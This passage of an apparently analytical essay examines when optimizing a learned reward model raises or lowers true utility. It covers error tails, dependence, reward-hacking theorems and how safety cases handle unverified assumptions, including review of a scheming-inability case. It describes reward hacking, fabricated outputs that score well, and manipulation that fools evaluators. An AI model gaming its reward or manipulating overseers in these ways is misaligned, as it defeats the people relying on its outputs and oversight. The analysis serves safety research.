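The two proxies differ only in that the second makes no errors on outputs outside the interval. On ordinary outputs the second is the better proxy. Its correlation with true utility is 0.52, compared with 0.45 for the first, and it gives better results at a threshold of 1. It does worse under strong selection because excellent outputs no longer get errors that raise their scores, while mediocre ones still do. When selection succeeds under light-tailed independent error, it does so partly because the proxy overrates excellent outputs as often as mediocre ones.

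Small changes to the example make the outcome worse. If the error occurs only when V is between −3 and −2, the same argument gives a limit of −2, well below the starting value. Expected V can also fall without limit. Suppose the error is normal with mean 0, and its variance is 1 when V is positive and 1 + |V| when V is negative, so that the proxy is noisier for worse outputs. The error is still unbiased, and its overall tail still falls faster than any exponential. Expected V is 2.6 at a threshold of 5 and 2.8 at a threshold of 10, but −4.9 at 20 and about −16 at 100. Only about one output in a trillion passes the threshold of 10, so no feasible best-of-n test would reveal the fall at higher thresholds.

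### When utility and error are jointly normal

Dependence does less damage when utility and error are jointly normal, a case that Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out in full. Let a be the variance of V, b the variance of X, and c their covariance, with both means zero. As the threshold m rises,

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U > m] \sim \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\, m.$$

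The fraction is the slope of the line that best predicts V from U. Its numerator is the covariance of V and U, and its denominator is the variance of U, which is positive. Whether V rises or falls therefore depends only on the sign of a + c.

| Variance of V (a) | Variance of X (b) | Covariance (c) | Change in expected V per unit of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
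| 4 | 1 | −1.5 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.5 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | −1.5 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 4 | −2 | −1 |

With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the slope is −0.5/2, or −0.25, so selecting for scores above 100 gives outputs with an average V of about −25. The last row is the case X = −2V. At c = −1 the proxy carries no information about V, so selection at any threshold leaves expected V unchanged, which is catastrophic Goodhart with only normal distributions.

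Majka and El-Mhamdi rule out these failures by assuming that V has a larger variance than X. A covariance cannot exceed $\sqrt{ab}$ in size, which is less than a when b is less than a, so a + c is positive. But the assumption is stronger than necessary. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −0.5, the error varies more than utility does, and V still grows by 0.13 per unit of threshold. The jointly normal case requires only that the proxy and true utility be positively correlated on ordinary outputs. The same condition applies under a KL penalty, where the optimal policy moves the mean of V to (a + c)/β.

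A negative covariance between utility and error helps when V has the larger variance, because it increases the slope. In the third row, the slope is above 1. The proxy underrates good outputs there, so an output that still reaches the threshold usually has a V above that threshold. When the error has the larger variance, a negative covariance reduces the slope and can make it negative.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also show that the correlation between the proxy and V among the selected outputs goes to zero as the threshold rises, whatever the covariance. They call this "benign" Goodhart if V still rises toward its maximum. They conclude that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both tails are light. This conclusion is too broad, because they prove it only for jointly normal variables that meet their condition on the variances. In the footnote example, V and the error X are each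 light-tailed but not jointly normal, and V levels off at 1 even though the proxy is positively correlated with it.

### When the worst outputs have the largest errors

Majka and El-Mhamdi's other case has a heavy-tailed error that depends on utility. V is exponential with mean 1, so its lowest possible value is 0. Given V = v, the chance that the error exceeds x is

$$\Pr(X > x \mid V = v) = \exp\!\left(-v\left[(x/\eta)^{b-1} - 1\right]\right), \qquad x > \eta,$$

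where η is the smallest possible error and b is now a shape parameter, here above 2. Low-utility outputs get the large errors. With b = 3 and η = 1, the chance of an error above 10 is 37% for an output with V = 0.01, and about 1 in 10⁴³ for an output with V = 1.

Averaged over all outputs, the error has a power-law tail, $\bar F(x) = (\eta/x)^{b-1}$. But at any fixed V above zero, the tail falls faster than any exponential. The heavy tail comes entirely from outputs with V close to 0. So a light tail at every level of utility guarantees neither a light tail overall nor safe optimization.

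Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that as the threshold m rises, expected V approaches $(\eta/m)^{b-1}$ and therefore goes to 0, the worst possible value. When b is larger, the overall tail is lighter and expected V falls faster. The table gives directly calculated values of expected V for b = 3 and b = 5, with η = 1.

| Threshold m | b = 3, overall tail $x^{-2}$ | b = 5, overall tail $x^{-4}$ |
|---|---|---|
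| 10 | 0.14 | 5.6 |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 0.018 |
| 30 | 0.0011 | 0.0000075 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 |

At m = 10, the limiting formula gives 0.01 and 0.0001, far from the actual values of 0.14 and 5.6. With b = 5, the probability of an error above 10 is 1 in 10,000, and the probability of a V above 9, which passes whatever the error, is about 1.2 in 10,000. So roughly half the selected outputs have a high V, and their average V is well above the starting value of 1. The lighter tail is better at thresholds of 10 and 20 but becomes worse before 30.

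A larger b makes the limit worse because it changes how the error depends on V, so this result does not mean that light tails are generally harmful. In this construction, b controls both the overall tail and that dependence. An output can have an error above x only if its V is about $1/x^{b-1}$ or less, so a larger b links large errors to even worse outputs.

### How bad the worst case can be

With independent error, expected V never ends below its starting value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang drop independence in their Theorem 6 and show that optimization can then drive V to minus infinity, even when the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of true utility.

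In their construction, −V is exponential with mean 1, so the best possible output has V = 0 and the average output has V = −1. At each level v, the error takes a fixed negative value half the time and follows a power law the other half. The negative value makes the mean zero, and the scale of the power law keeps the variance the same at every v. Only the shape of the tail varies. The power-law density falls like $x^{-\beta_v}$, with

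$$\beta_v = 4 + \frac{1}{1 - v}.$$

The error's tail exponent is 5 for the best outputs and approaches 4 as outputs get worse, so worse outputs have thicker tails. A test that compared only the error's mean and variance across quality levels would find no difference.

As the threshold t rises, selection increasingly favors outputs with thicker error tails. Thicker tails occur at lower values of V, which become exponentially rarer. Leaving out factors that matter little, selection gives a level v = −h a weight proportional to

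$$\exp\!\left(-h - \frac{\ln t}{1 + h}\right).$$

The first term in the exponent reflects how rare the level is, and the second how thick its error tail is. The weight is greatest when $1 + h = \sqrt{\ln t}$, so typical selected outputs have a V near $1 - \sqrt{\ln t}$, which decreases without bound as $t$ grows.

But the fall is extremely slow. With an error variance of 1, the most favored V is about −3 at a threshold of a million, and about −14 at a threshold of 10¹⁰⁰. Fewer than one output in 10²⁰ passes even the threshold of a million. The theorem proves that matching means and variances cannot guarantee safety, but it does not give a realistic estimate of how much harm a finite amount of optimization would do. El-Mhamdi and Hoang conclude more generally that strong optimization favors whichever values of V have the thickest error tails, so the selected outputs are very bad if those values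 are.

### When dependence helps

Dependence can also allow optimization to increase true utility when the error is heavy-tailed. Suppose the error follows the power law $\bar F_X(x) = x^{-3}$ for x ≥ 1, and true utility is always its square root, V = √X. The tail of V is then $t^{-6}$, lighter than the error's by a factor of t³, so both tail conditions of Theorem 5 of Kwa and colleagues hold. If V and X were independent, expected V would return to its starting value of 1.2 as the threshold rises. But because V increases with X, a high score requires a high V. At a threshold of 10,000, the selected outputs have an average V of about 119, and this average grows without limit as the threshold rises.

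The proof of Theorem 5 relies on a very high score usually coming from one very large term. This can remain true without independence. *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables* (2008) gives conditions on how strong the dependence may be, for heavy-tailed variables that are independent once some shared information is known. For example, error and utility might both depend on the topic of a prompt but vary independently within each topic. Under stronger dependence, a very high score may no longer come from one large term, as when the two terms are always equal. Even when it does come from one large term, and that term is the error, what happens to true utility still depends on the average V of outputs with very large errors. That average equals the starting value under independence, approaches 0 in Majka and El-Mhamdi's construction, and grows without limit when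 V = √X.

### Weaker conditions that are enough

So the favorable theorems need some condition on the joint distribution of utility and error that keeps high scores from coming mainly from poor outputs, but that condition doesn't have to be independence. Positive correlation is enough in the jointly normal case, and two other conditions are also enough.

One weaker condition is that errors favor better outputs at least as much as worse ones, meaning that for every x, the chance that the error exceeds x never falls as V rises. Independence is the special case where this chance stays constant. Under this condition, the factor $\mathbb{E}[e^{X/\beta} \mid V = v]$ never falls as v rises, so it never reduces the advantage that $e^{v/\beta}$ gives to better outputs. Expected V under the KL-optimal policy is then at least as high as it would be without error. The conclusion of Theorem 4 therefore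 still holds, as long as the tails are light enough for the optimal policy to exist.

The argument for Theorem 6 also works if, at every level of V, errors above x + 1 become vanishingly rare compared with errors above x as x grows. For any level c, outputs with V below c pass the threshold t no more often than outputs at c do. Outputs with V above c + 1 pass at least as often as outputs at c would if the threshold were one unit lower. As t rises, the ratio of the second probability to the first grows without limit, so the share of selected outputs with V below c falls to zero. This holds for every c, so expected V grows without limit.

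A reward model can easily violate this condition by scoring the best outputs too low. For example, if its score has a ceiling of 10, an output with V = 12 must have an error of −2 or lower, while an output with V = 5 can have an error of up to +5.

The other condition allows for such ceilings. It requires only that the average true utility of outputs with a given proxy score,

$$g(u) = \mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u],$$

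never falls as the score u rises. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use the key step in a proof about best-of-n and related methods. Best-of-n, selection above a threshold and the KL-optimal policy all change how often each score occurs, but leave the relative probabilities of outputs with the same score unchanged. Expected V is therefore the average of g over the new distribution of scores.

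Stronger optimization always shifts that distribution upward. If u is an output's percentile by proxy score, from 0 to 1, best-of-n gives it the density $nu^{n-1}$. Going from n = 4 to n = 16 multiplies this density by $4u^{12}$, which increases with u. The chance of exceeding any given score therefore rises, and the average of any function that never decreases with the score cannot fall. Weakening the KL penalty or raising the threshold has the same effect. None of this requires independence or any assumption about the tail of the error.

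The guarantee is weaker than that of Theorems 4 and 6, because expected V need not grow without limit and levels off if g does. But more optimization never lowers expected V, and if g rises at all, expected V ends above its starting value. In the jointly normal case, g is a straight line, so the condition requires only a nonnegative slope. The footnote example violates the condition because g falls from 0.87 at a score of 2 to 0.45 at a score of 3.

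The condition also covers only methods that treat outputs with the same score alike, which reinforcement learning may not do before it reaches the optimal policy. If two kinds of response earn the same score but the worse kind is easier to learn, training can make that kind more common and lower true utility, even though g never falls.

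## Requirement or forecast, and who has to show what

A failure theorem describes what happens when its conditions hold, but not how often they hold. Two people can both accept the proof that strong selection is useless when error is independent and has a much heavier tail than utility, even if one thinks 1% of reward models have such error and the other thinks 90% do.

The main argument for the conditional reading is that Kwa and colleagues prove failure in their Theorem 5 and success in their Theorem 6, so their paper as a whole is not evidence for either outcome. Anyone who cites Theorem 5 as a warning about a particular reward model has to explain why that model's error falls under Theorem 5. The error could instead fall under Theorem 6, or under neither theorem, as exponential error does.

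The conditional reading also helps diagnose failures. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) found that optimizing small reward models too far lowered quality, as measured by a stronger scorer. Kwa and colleagues, by contrast, found that open reward models look light-tailed. Light-tailed error that is independent of utility should not produce such a decline, so at least one of the two conditions must have failed. They think independence failed, but they also consider it possible that a better search would find heavy tails in the open models, or that the reward models in the earlier experiment had heavier tails than the open ones. Further measurement is needed to tell which explanation is right.

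### Reasons to expect failure

The forecast reading needs evidence that real errors meet the conditions for failure. In the discussion under Kwa's follow-up post, one of the people who wrote the proofs gave two reasons for expecting heavy-tailed error. First, Goodhart's law is common, and most metrics keep working only because people notice when they stop tracking the goal and revise them. Second, reinforcement learning systems that exploit flaws in their rewards often reach very high scores. He allowed for an exception if the reward model is as capable as the policy and developers keep updating the reward model with new data.

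The first reason is weaker than it looks, because Goodhart failures can also come from light-tailed error that depends on utility. Very high scores are more direct evidence about the tail, but the examples are mostly from hand-written rewards in games and simulations. Kwa and colleagues add that heavy-tailed distributions are common in real applications, such as financial returns. But a trading system is supposed to produce profit, so the heavy tail in returns belongs to true utility at least as much as to error.

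The case for expecting dependence is stronger. Kwa and colleagues write that independence seems not to hold in practice. But Theorem 5 and the success theorems all assume independence, so none of them would apply. Theorems 1 and 3 do not need it, but they prove only that bad policies exist. A forecaster who expects dependence therefore has to add the claim that the outputs with the largest errors tend to be poor ones.

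*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect this. Reward hacking means earning a high proxy reward without doing what the system's designers wanted. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that it is an "inevitable consequence of optimization under information bottlenecks". A reward model compresses the many dimensions of human goals into one score, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may score the same. Training then favors the fabricated proof if it is easier to produce.

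Selection can work even when outputs of very different quality share a score, as long as average quality rises with the score. The compression alone therefore does not imply failure. The forecast depends on the last step, that training reaches bad outputs with high scores more easily than good ones. That may often be true, but it depends on the task and the training method.

A more ambitious argument for the forecast reading uses theorems whose conditions supposedly hold almost everywhere. Three papers come closest to providing one.

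### Limited resources and an incomplete objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a robot that changes the world for a human who cares about L attributes. The robot's proxy objective can include only J of them, with J < L. The human's utility rises with every attribute, and the proxy rises with every attribute it includes. The possible states s are those with C(s) ≤ 0. C also rises with every attribute, so increasing any attribute uses up some of a limited resource. Their example is a recommender system that optimizes advertising revenue and engagement quality while ignoring content diversity and community well-being.

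Their Theorem 1 shows that if the robot settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the robot could trade a little of it for more of a mentioned attribute.

Whether this is harmful depends on two further conditions in their Theorem 2. First, for every utility level u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u must be compact (closed and bounded). Roughly, this means that a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or has utility below u. Second, at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall far enough. If both conditions hold, optimization eventually brings utility down to u or below. However low u is, this happens if the attribute's minimum is low enough.

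Suppose answers have an accuracy a and a readability r, with a + r ≤ 4, and true utility is

$$V = 2 - e^{-a} - e^{-r}.$$

The first answers have accuracy a = 0 and readability r = 4, so V = 0.98. A robot that optimizes only accuracy improves the answers at first, and V peaks at 1.73 when a and r are both 2. The robot then keeps trading readability for accuracy, which lowers V, until readability reaches its minimum.

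| Lowest possible readability | Final accuracy | Final true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.58 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.98 |
| −1 | 5 | −0.73 |
| −5 | 9 | −146 |

If readability cannot fall below 1, fully optimizing the incomplete proxy still leaves the human better off than at the start. The large losses appear only when readability can become very bad.

The compactness condition matters too. If V were a + r, one unit of accuracy would always make up for one unit of readability. Utility would stay at 4 however far the robot went, and the possible states with V ≥ 4 would form an unbounded line. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns are enough for compactness if utility and cost are each a sum of separate terms for the attributes. The value of one more unit of an attribute, divided by its cost, must never rise as the attribute grows and must approach zero, and the cost of a unit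 must stay above some positive minimum.

Diminishing returns are common, so the first condition is not very demanding. The second is easier to meet for a system that acts in the world than for one that writes a single short answer, because the system that acts can usually do more damage. The theorem also assumes that the robot maximizes the proxy, which ordinary training with early stopping does not do.

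A reader of Thomas and Kwa's post objected that the resource assumption makes the result unsurprising and perhaps misleading, because it rules out improving several attributes at once. This goes too far, since a robot that starts with some of the resource unused can raise every attribute until the resource runs out. But the objection is right about the constraint itself, which never changes. Nothing the robot does can reduce the resources needed for both accuracy and readability, as better tools or cleaner data might. If such improvements continued faster than the robot used them up, the theorem would not apply.

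In the same paper, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that there are two ways to gain utility from an incomplete proxy, under the same compactness condition and some extra smoothness and curvature assumptions. In one, the robot must leave the attributes missing from the proxy unchanged, so any gain on a suitably chosen proxy is also a gain in true utility.

In the other, the human regularly revises the objective so that it includes the attributes with the highest value per unit of resources used. The robot must be efficient, meaning that it sacrifices an omitted attribute only when this improves the proxy, and it must not change the world too much between revisions. In the example, accuracy is at first worth 55 times as much per unit as readability. A human who had the robot optimize accuracy and stopped it at a = r = 2 would get the best possible result. Without the efficiency assumption,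 the strategy with the best worst case is to switch the robot off immediately. The assumptions that guarantee disaster under a fixed objective therefore still allow steady improvement if the human keeps revising it.

### Policies that the two rewards rank in opposite orders

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, need much weaker conditions. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

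$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi'),$$

where J is a policy's expected total reward. The pair is unhackable if no such policies exist, so that raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 point per clean room, and the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this pair is unhackable, because any gain on the proxy is at least 1 point and leaving the kitchen dirty loses at most 1 point of true reward. The pair becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. A policy that cleans only the attic, half the time, earns an average of 0.5 on both rewards. A policy that always cleans only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the two rewards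 rank these policies in opposite orders.

Their Theorem 1 generalizes this. Suppose the available policies include an open set, meaning some policy together with every small change to its action probabilities. Then two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. This holds in any environment with finitely many states and actions, even if only near-optimal or almost deterministic policies are considered. With a finite list of policies, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

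A language model has too few parameters to change its probabilities independently in every possible context, so its policies may not include an open set. Its reward model can still be hackable, because hackability requires only one pair of policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders.

But hackability is a weak property, because a proxy can be hackable even when optimizing it works. When the error is normal and independent of true utility, Theorem 6 of Kwa and colleagues guarantees that selection on the proxy raises true utility without limit. Yet one output might have a utility of 0 and an error of 3, and another a utility of 1 and no error. A policy that always gives the first output has a higher proxy score than one that always gives the second (3 versus 1) but lower true utility, which makes the proxy hackable.

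The definition also treats both directions of disagreement between the proxy and the true reward alike. Skalse and colleagues point out that a dishwashing robot's reward is hackable because solving climate change would score badly on it, though nobody expects the robot to discover how to do that. They call their definition "arguably too strict" and write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". Yet they also conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and so "cannot be safely optimized". This follows only if "safely" means with a guarantee that no increase in the proxy can ever do harm. The theorem does not show that training will do harm.

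*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), by Laidlaw and colleagues, gives a later definition that is closer to what a developer wants to know. A proxy is hackable if it correlates with the true reward under the reference policy, but the policy that maximizes the proxy has a lower true reward than the reference policy. A proxy with independent normal error is not hackable by this definition. Ranking one pair of policies in the wrong order is far from enough to make a proxy hackable.

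### Evaluation that leaves something out

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, make the strongest claim of inevitability. They call reward hacking "a structural inevitability" and derive it from five axioms intended to be undeniable to any alignment researcher. One axiom concerns tools. The main result rests on the other four: quality has several dimensions, evaluation captures fewer dimensions than quality has, the system responds to evaluation, and its resources are finite.

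In their model, a system divides a fixed amount of effort among N qualities, of which the evaluation covers K. The developer gives quality i the weight $w_i$, and the evaluation gives each covered quality a positive weight $r_i$. The system behaves as if its own weights were

$$\tilde w_i = \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i \;\text{ if covered,} \qquad \tilde w_i = (1-\lambda) w_i \;\text{ if not.}$$

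λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the system's behavior that comes from the evaluation rather than the developer's own goal. Qualities the evaluation doesn't cover lose the largest share of their proper weight. According to the paper's Proposition 1, the system puts too little effort into these qualities, and overall quality is below the best that the same effort could achieve.

Suppose two qualities matter equally, each equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and total effort is 1. The evaluation covers only the first quality, with a weight of 1. Splitting the effort evenly gives the highest possible sum of the two qualities, about 1.414.

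| λ | Effort on the uncovered quality | Total quality | Shortfall from the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% | 1.412 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 1.342 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 1.095 | 23% |

Proposition 1 holds in every row. Now suppose the system began by spending 5% of its effort on the covered quality and 95% on the other, for a total of 1.198. Training improves the system if λ is 0.1 or 0.5 and makes it worse if λ is 0.9. The proposition compares the trained system with an ideal, not with the system before training. It proves that the trained system must fall short of that ideal, possibly by a tiny amount. A Goodhart failure in the sense of Kwa and colleagues instead means that the system ends up no better than it started.

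The proof also assumes that the evaluation gives some qualities no weight, which the axioms don't require. The second axiom requires only that the evaluation have fewer dimensions than quality. A single score equal to the developer's objective, the weighted sum of all the qualities, would satisfy that axiom and cause no distortion. Wang and Huang argue that a single score loses the most information and leaves every other direction in quality space uncontrolled. But if the score is the true objective, small changes in those other directions don't affect the objective.

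In practice no evaluation reports the true objective exactly, so some distortion can safely be predicted, but its size has to be measured. Wang and Huang say that correlations between qualities reduce the distortion, because effort spent on a quality the evaluation covers may also improve one it leaves out. They also exclude cases where evaluation covers every dimension, as formal verification might.

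Their Proposition 2 is about systems that use many tools. Each tool adds a quality to evaluate, and so does each pair of tools that interact, so the number of qualities grows with the square of the number of tools. Suppose a tenth of all pairs interact and the developer can evaluate five qualities per tool. Evaluation then covers at most 84% of the qualities with 100 tools and at most 10% with 1,000. Wang and Huang infer that distortion grows as coverage falls, but Proposition 1 does not establish this, because the interactions that nobody evaluates may matter little.

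The three papers compare as follows.

| Paper | Main conditions | How demanding | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | The proxy omits attributes; fixed constraint; compactness; a low floor on an omitted attribute; complete optimization | Diminishing returns are common; the low floor and complete optimization are substantial assumptions | Utility ends as low as one likes, given a low enough floor |
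| Skalse and colleagues | The policies include an open set; neither reward is constant; the rewards rank policies differently | Very little | Some increase in the proxy would lower the true reward |
| Wang and Huang | The evaluation gives some qualities no weight and partly drives behavior | Little, though more than the axioms state | Quality falls short of the best possible |

Of the three theorems, those with conditions that are easier to meet have weaker conclusions. Nearly every reward model is hackable and falls short of some ideal, but neither fact implies that training will make a model worse. One theorem does imply serious harm, but someone would have to check that its conditions hold. So none of the three supports a general forecast of failure without further evidence.

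### Objections from readers of the independence theorems

The conditional reading also has problems. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected to Thomas and Kwa that independence seems implausible, and that assuming it misses the main reason to worry about Goodhart's law. A proxy is usually a good guide to the goal in the ordinary situations that led someone to choose it, but elsewhere it may be unrelated or opposed to the goal. Smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but not in a world with more artificial faces than people. Similarly, an expert's normally informative opinion of an alignment proposal stops being informative if the proposal contains superhuman manipulation.

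Such a change is easy to write in the form U = V + X. Suppose utility and error are independent standard normals for ordinary outputs, but one output in a million is manipulative and has a utility of −3 and a proxy score of 10. Every tail is light, and a sample of a few thousand outputs would almost certainly look normal and independent. Yet among outputs scoring above 8, about 99% are manipulative and the average utility is close to −3. Selecting for scores above 10 would exclude the manipulative outputs, so the theoretical limit is still excellent, but fewer than one output in a trillion scores that high.

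Thomas and Kwa largely accepted the point. They had set out to study "regressional" Goodhart, in which selecting for a high score also selects for noise, and wanted to show that optimization can fail even when error is unrelated to utility. They thought it was more important overall to understand "extremal" Goodhart, in which the relation between proxy and goal breaks down at extreme values, and referred to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell and to Skalse and colleagues for earlier formal work on it. Their reply successfully defends the failure theorem, but Kosoy's objection still applies to the success theorems, and it also limits what a check on ordinary outputs can establish.

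Another reader argued that if independence is a bad assumption, Thomas and Kwa's advice to developers amounts to having an account of why training or dependence works in their favor, which the reader called "almost a null advice". Thomas and Kwa replied that they expected similar results under much weaker assumptions. The reader answered that any weaker assumption would also need an account of the realistic situations in which it holds.

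Both were partly right. The most obvious weaker assumption, that error averages zero at every level of utility, is not enough, but others are, such as average true utility never falling as the proxy score rises. That condition is specific, and data can be checked for violations of it. So the advice is meaningful once it specifies the kind of dependence that helps. The reader's demand for realism remains, because the condition has to hold at the scores optimization will reach.

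A third criticism was that "catastrophic Goodhart" could encourage companies to go "full speed ahead", because they might conclude that they have nothing to lose if the worst outcome is no worse than not optimizing. Thomas and Kwa answered that the starting point may be bad. They suggested that, for a very capable system, the outcome before alignment training might be like putting the world into a random state, which would be a global catastrophe. A simpler answer is that the guarantee against ending below the start depends on independence, and utility can fall without limit if independence fails. A company that relied on the guarantee would therefore need evidence for independence, the assumption that critics find least plausible.

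### What "requirement" means

The success theorems give sufficient but not necessary conditions. Light tails and independence are enough for some results, but optimization can succeed without either. For example, if utility is the square root of a heavy-tailed error, both conditions fail, yet selection still raises utility without limit. Evidence against independence therefore removes one argument for safety but doesn't show that optimization will fail.

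Conversely, the absence of a failure condition does not guarantee success. Optimization can stall when the error is exponential and does harm when X = −2V, though neither error has a heavy tail.

Two of the results above give necessary and sufficient conditions, but not for the safety of a particular training run. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result, compactness determines whether every incomplete proxy becomes arbitrarily harmful once the floor is low enough. Without compactness, at least one incomplete proxy avoids that loss along at least one path, but other proxies may not. In Skalse and colleagues' result, a nontrivial proxy must rank all policies as the true reward does to be unhackable, but a proxy can be safe to use without being unhackable.

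So under the conditional reading, a "requirement" should mean the condition or an adequate substitute. A substitute is adequate if it supports the same conclusion for the optimization method and range of scores the developer will use, and if there is evidence that it holds. For example, a limit on optimization can substitute for independence. In the three-response example from the first section, independence fails, yet choosing the best of four responses still raises average quality, so a developer who could show that selection would stop at four responses would not need independence.

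### Who has to show what

The burden of proof falls on whoever makes a claim, and different claims need different evidence.

| Claim | What the person making it has to show |
|---|---|
| Optimizing this reward model will fail | A failure condition holds, and training will reach the outputs where it matters |
| Optimizing this reward model up to a stated limit is safe | A success condition or an adequate substitute holds up to that limit |
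| Nobody has shown that optimizing this reward model is safe | The argument for safety relies on an assumption without enough evidence |

The third claim is much easier to support than the first, because a critic who makes it does not have to predict failure. A developer therefore cannot answer it by pointing out that failure is unproven. But the critic needs new evidence to move from the third claim to the first. Maier and colleagues make the first kind of claim when they call strong Goodhart a plausible default, so they have to show more than that nobody knows the distribution of the error.

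People also disagree about what to assume in the meantime. Thomas and Kwa suggested that developers need a reason to think training differs from simply selecting highly rated outputs. One reader objected that training has many tendencies of its own. The reply relied on an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in which reinforcement learning and selection showed similar patterns of improvement and decline. That measurement is a reasonable basis for a default, but it comes from one family of models, and evidence about a particular training run should override that default.

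Someone has to decide whether to release a model even if neither side has proved its case. Releasing it assumes that it is safe enough, so the developer has to support that claim. Other safety-critical industries have a standard form for doing this.

### How safety cases treat unverified assumptions

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965 and that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include it in their safety frameworks. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed it for the most capable AI systems, partly because an explicit argument makes it easier for outsiders to find gaps. In a safety case, a warrant is the reason the evidence or lower-level claims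 support a conclusion, and a defeater is a doubt that could undermine a step.

A Goodhart theorem could serve as a warrant, linking a conclusion about safety to the claims that support it. The conclusion might be that optimizing a reward model up to some KL divergence will not reduce true quality. The supporting claims would concern the tail of the reward model's error, how that error depends on true quality, and the optimization method. Each claim would need its own evidence.

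*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) shows how reviewers treat such an argument. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on Google DeepMind's published safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argues that a model can cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims only if it is both as stealthy as the most skilled humans and aware of its own situation. It then uses tests to argue that Gemini lacks at least one of these two traits.

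The reviewers first disputed the claim that severe harm requires such stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital cost more than $460 million, both without any concealment. The same objection applies to an argument that a reward model is safe because failure requires heavy tails and its error has none, since X = −2V is a failure without heavy tails.

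They then found that the test results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did not show the relevant abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked them in real use. Similarly, a sample of ordinary outputs can provide fairly good evidence about how a reward model scores ordinary outputs, but little evidence about how it scores the rare ones that optimization will favor.

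When a safety case relies on an established theory, Barrett and colleagues would have reviewers check that the theory applies in the context and that its criteria hold. They also say that nobody can accept the remaining risk if defeaters (doubts about the case) remain unmitigated. DeepMind had listed several defeaters to its own case, and the reviewers objected that it neither estimated the resulting risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

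*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) applies a similar approach to a worked case that builds on DeepMind's. An earlier draft included a warrant that treated two forms of oversight as equivalent. The final version withdraws it because evidence was lacking for substituting one for the other. Other defeaters remain open. They mark places where the case needs more evidence or a better argument, and the paper warns against treating them as evidence that the case will fail.

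These two positions are consistent. An open defeater is a reason not to accept a safety claim, not a prediction of harm, and unverified independence should be treated the same way. A developer who relies on Theorem 4 or Theorem 6 without evidence about dependence has an unsupported warrant and should find the evidence or withdraw the warrant, although the reward model may still turn out to be safe.

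The worked case also allows some safeguards to substitute for others. Many of its defeaters would be fatal to an argument that relied only on the system's inability to do harm, but they matter less here because the case also relies on monitoring and other controls. Similarly, evidence of dependence would defeat an argument based on independence alone, but would matter less to one that also relied on limiting optimization and testing the results.

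*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) suggests that developers decide which open defeaters to work on first by ranking them on how much they would reduce confidence in the main claim, whether they would break its logic, how likely they are to be right and how much work they would take to resolve. By these criteria, dependence should usually come before the exact shape of the tail, because it is more likely to be a real problem and no tail is light enough to make up for the wrong kind of dependence.

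Some doubt will remain whatever the developer does. Feakins and colleagues describe the usual practice, in which a named risk owner decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. British regulation requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets the owner stop when further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Developers may therefore keep an assumption that nobody can fully verify in a safety case, if they state it openly, describe what they did to limit the damage if it is false, and identify who accepted the risk. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the same principle helps with existential risks, where even a negligible chance of catastrophe would otherwise seem infinitely severe.

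Feakins and colleagues discuss an argument by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that safety cases harm people's reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence instead. A team that has to argue for safety may well look for support and overlook problems. External review and candor are partial remedies. For example, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) concludes that its own argument "is not strong with current techniques".

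Feakins and colleagues also object that AI developers tend to build the argument after the system is finished. They argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their design, not because test flights end without a crash. For a reward model, this would mean choosing the training data, the form of the reward and the limit on optimization with the theorem's conditions in mind, so that the evidence that those conditions hold does not come entirely from tests of the finished model.

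## Restating the condition so that it can be checked

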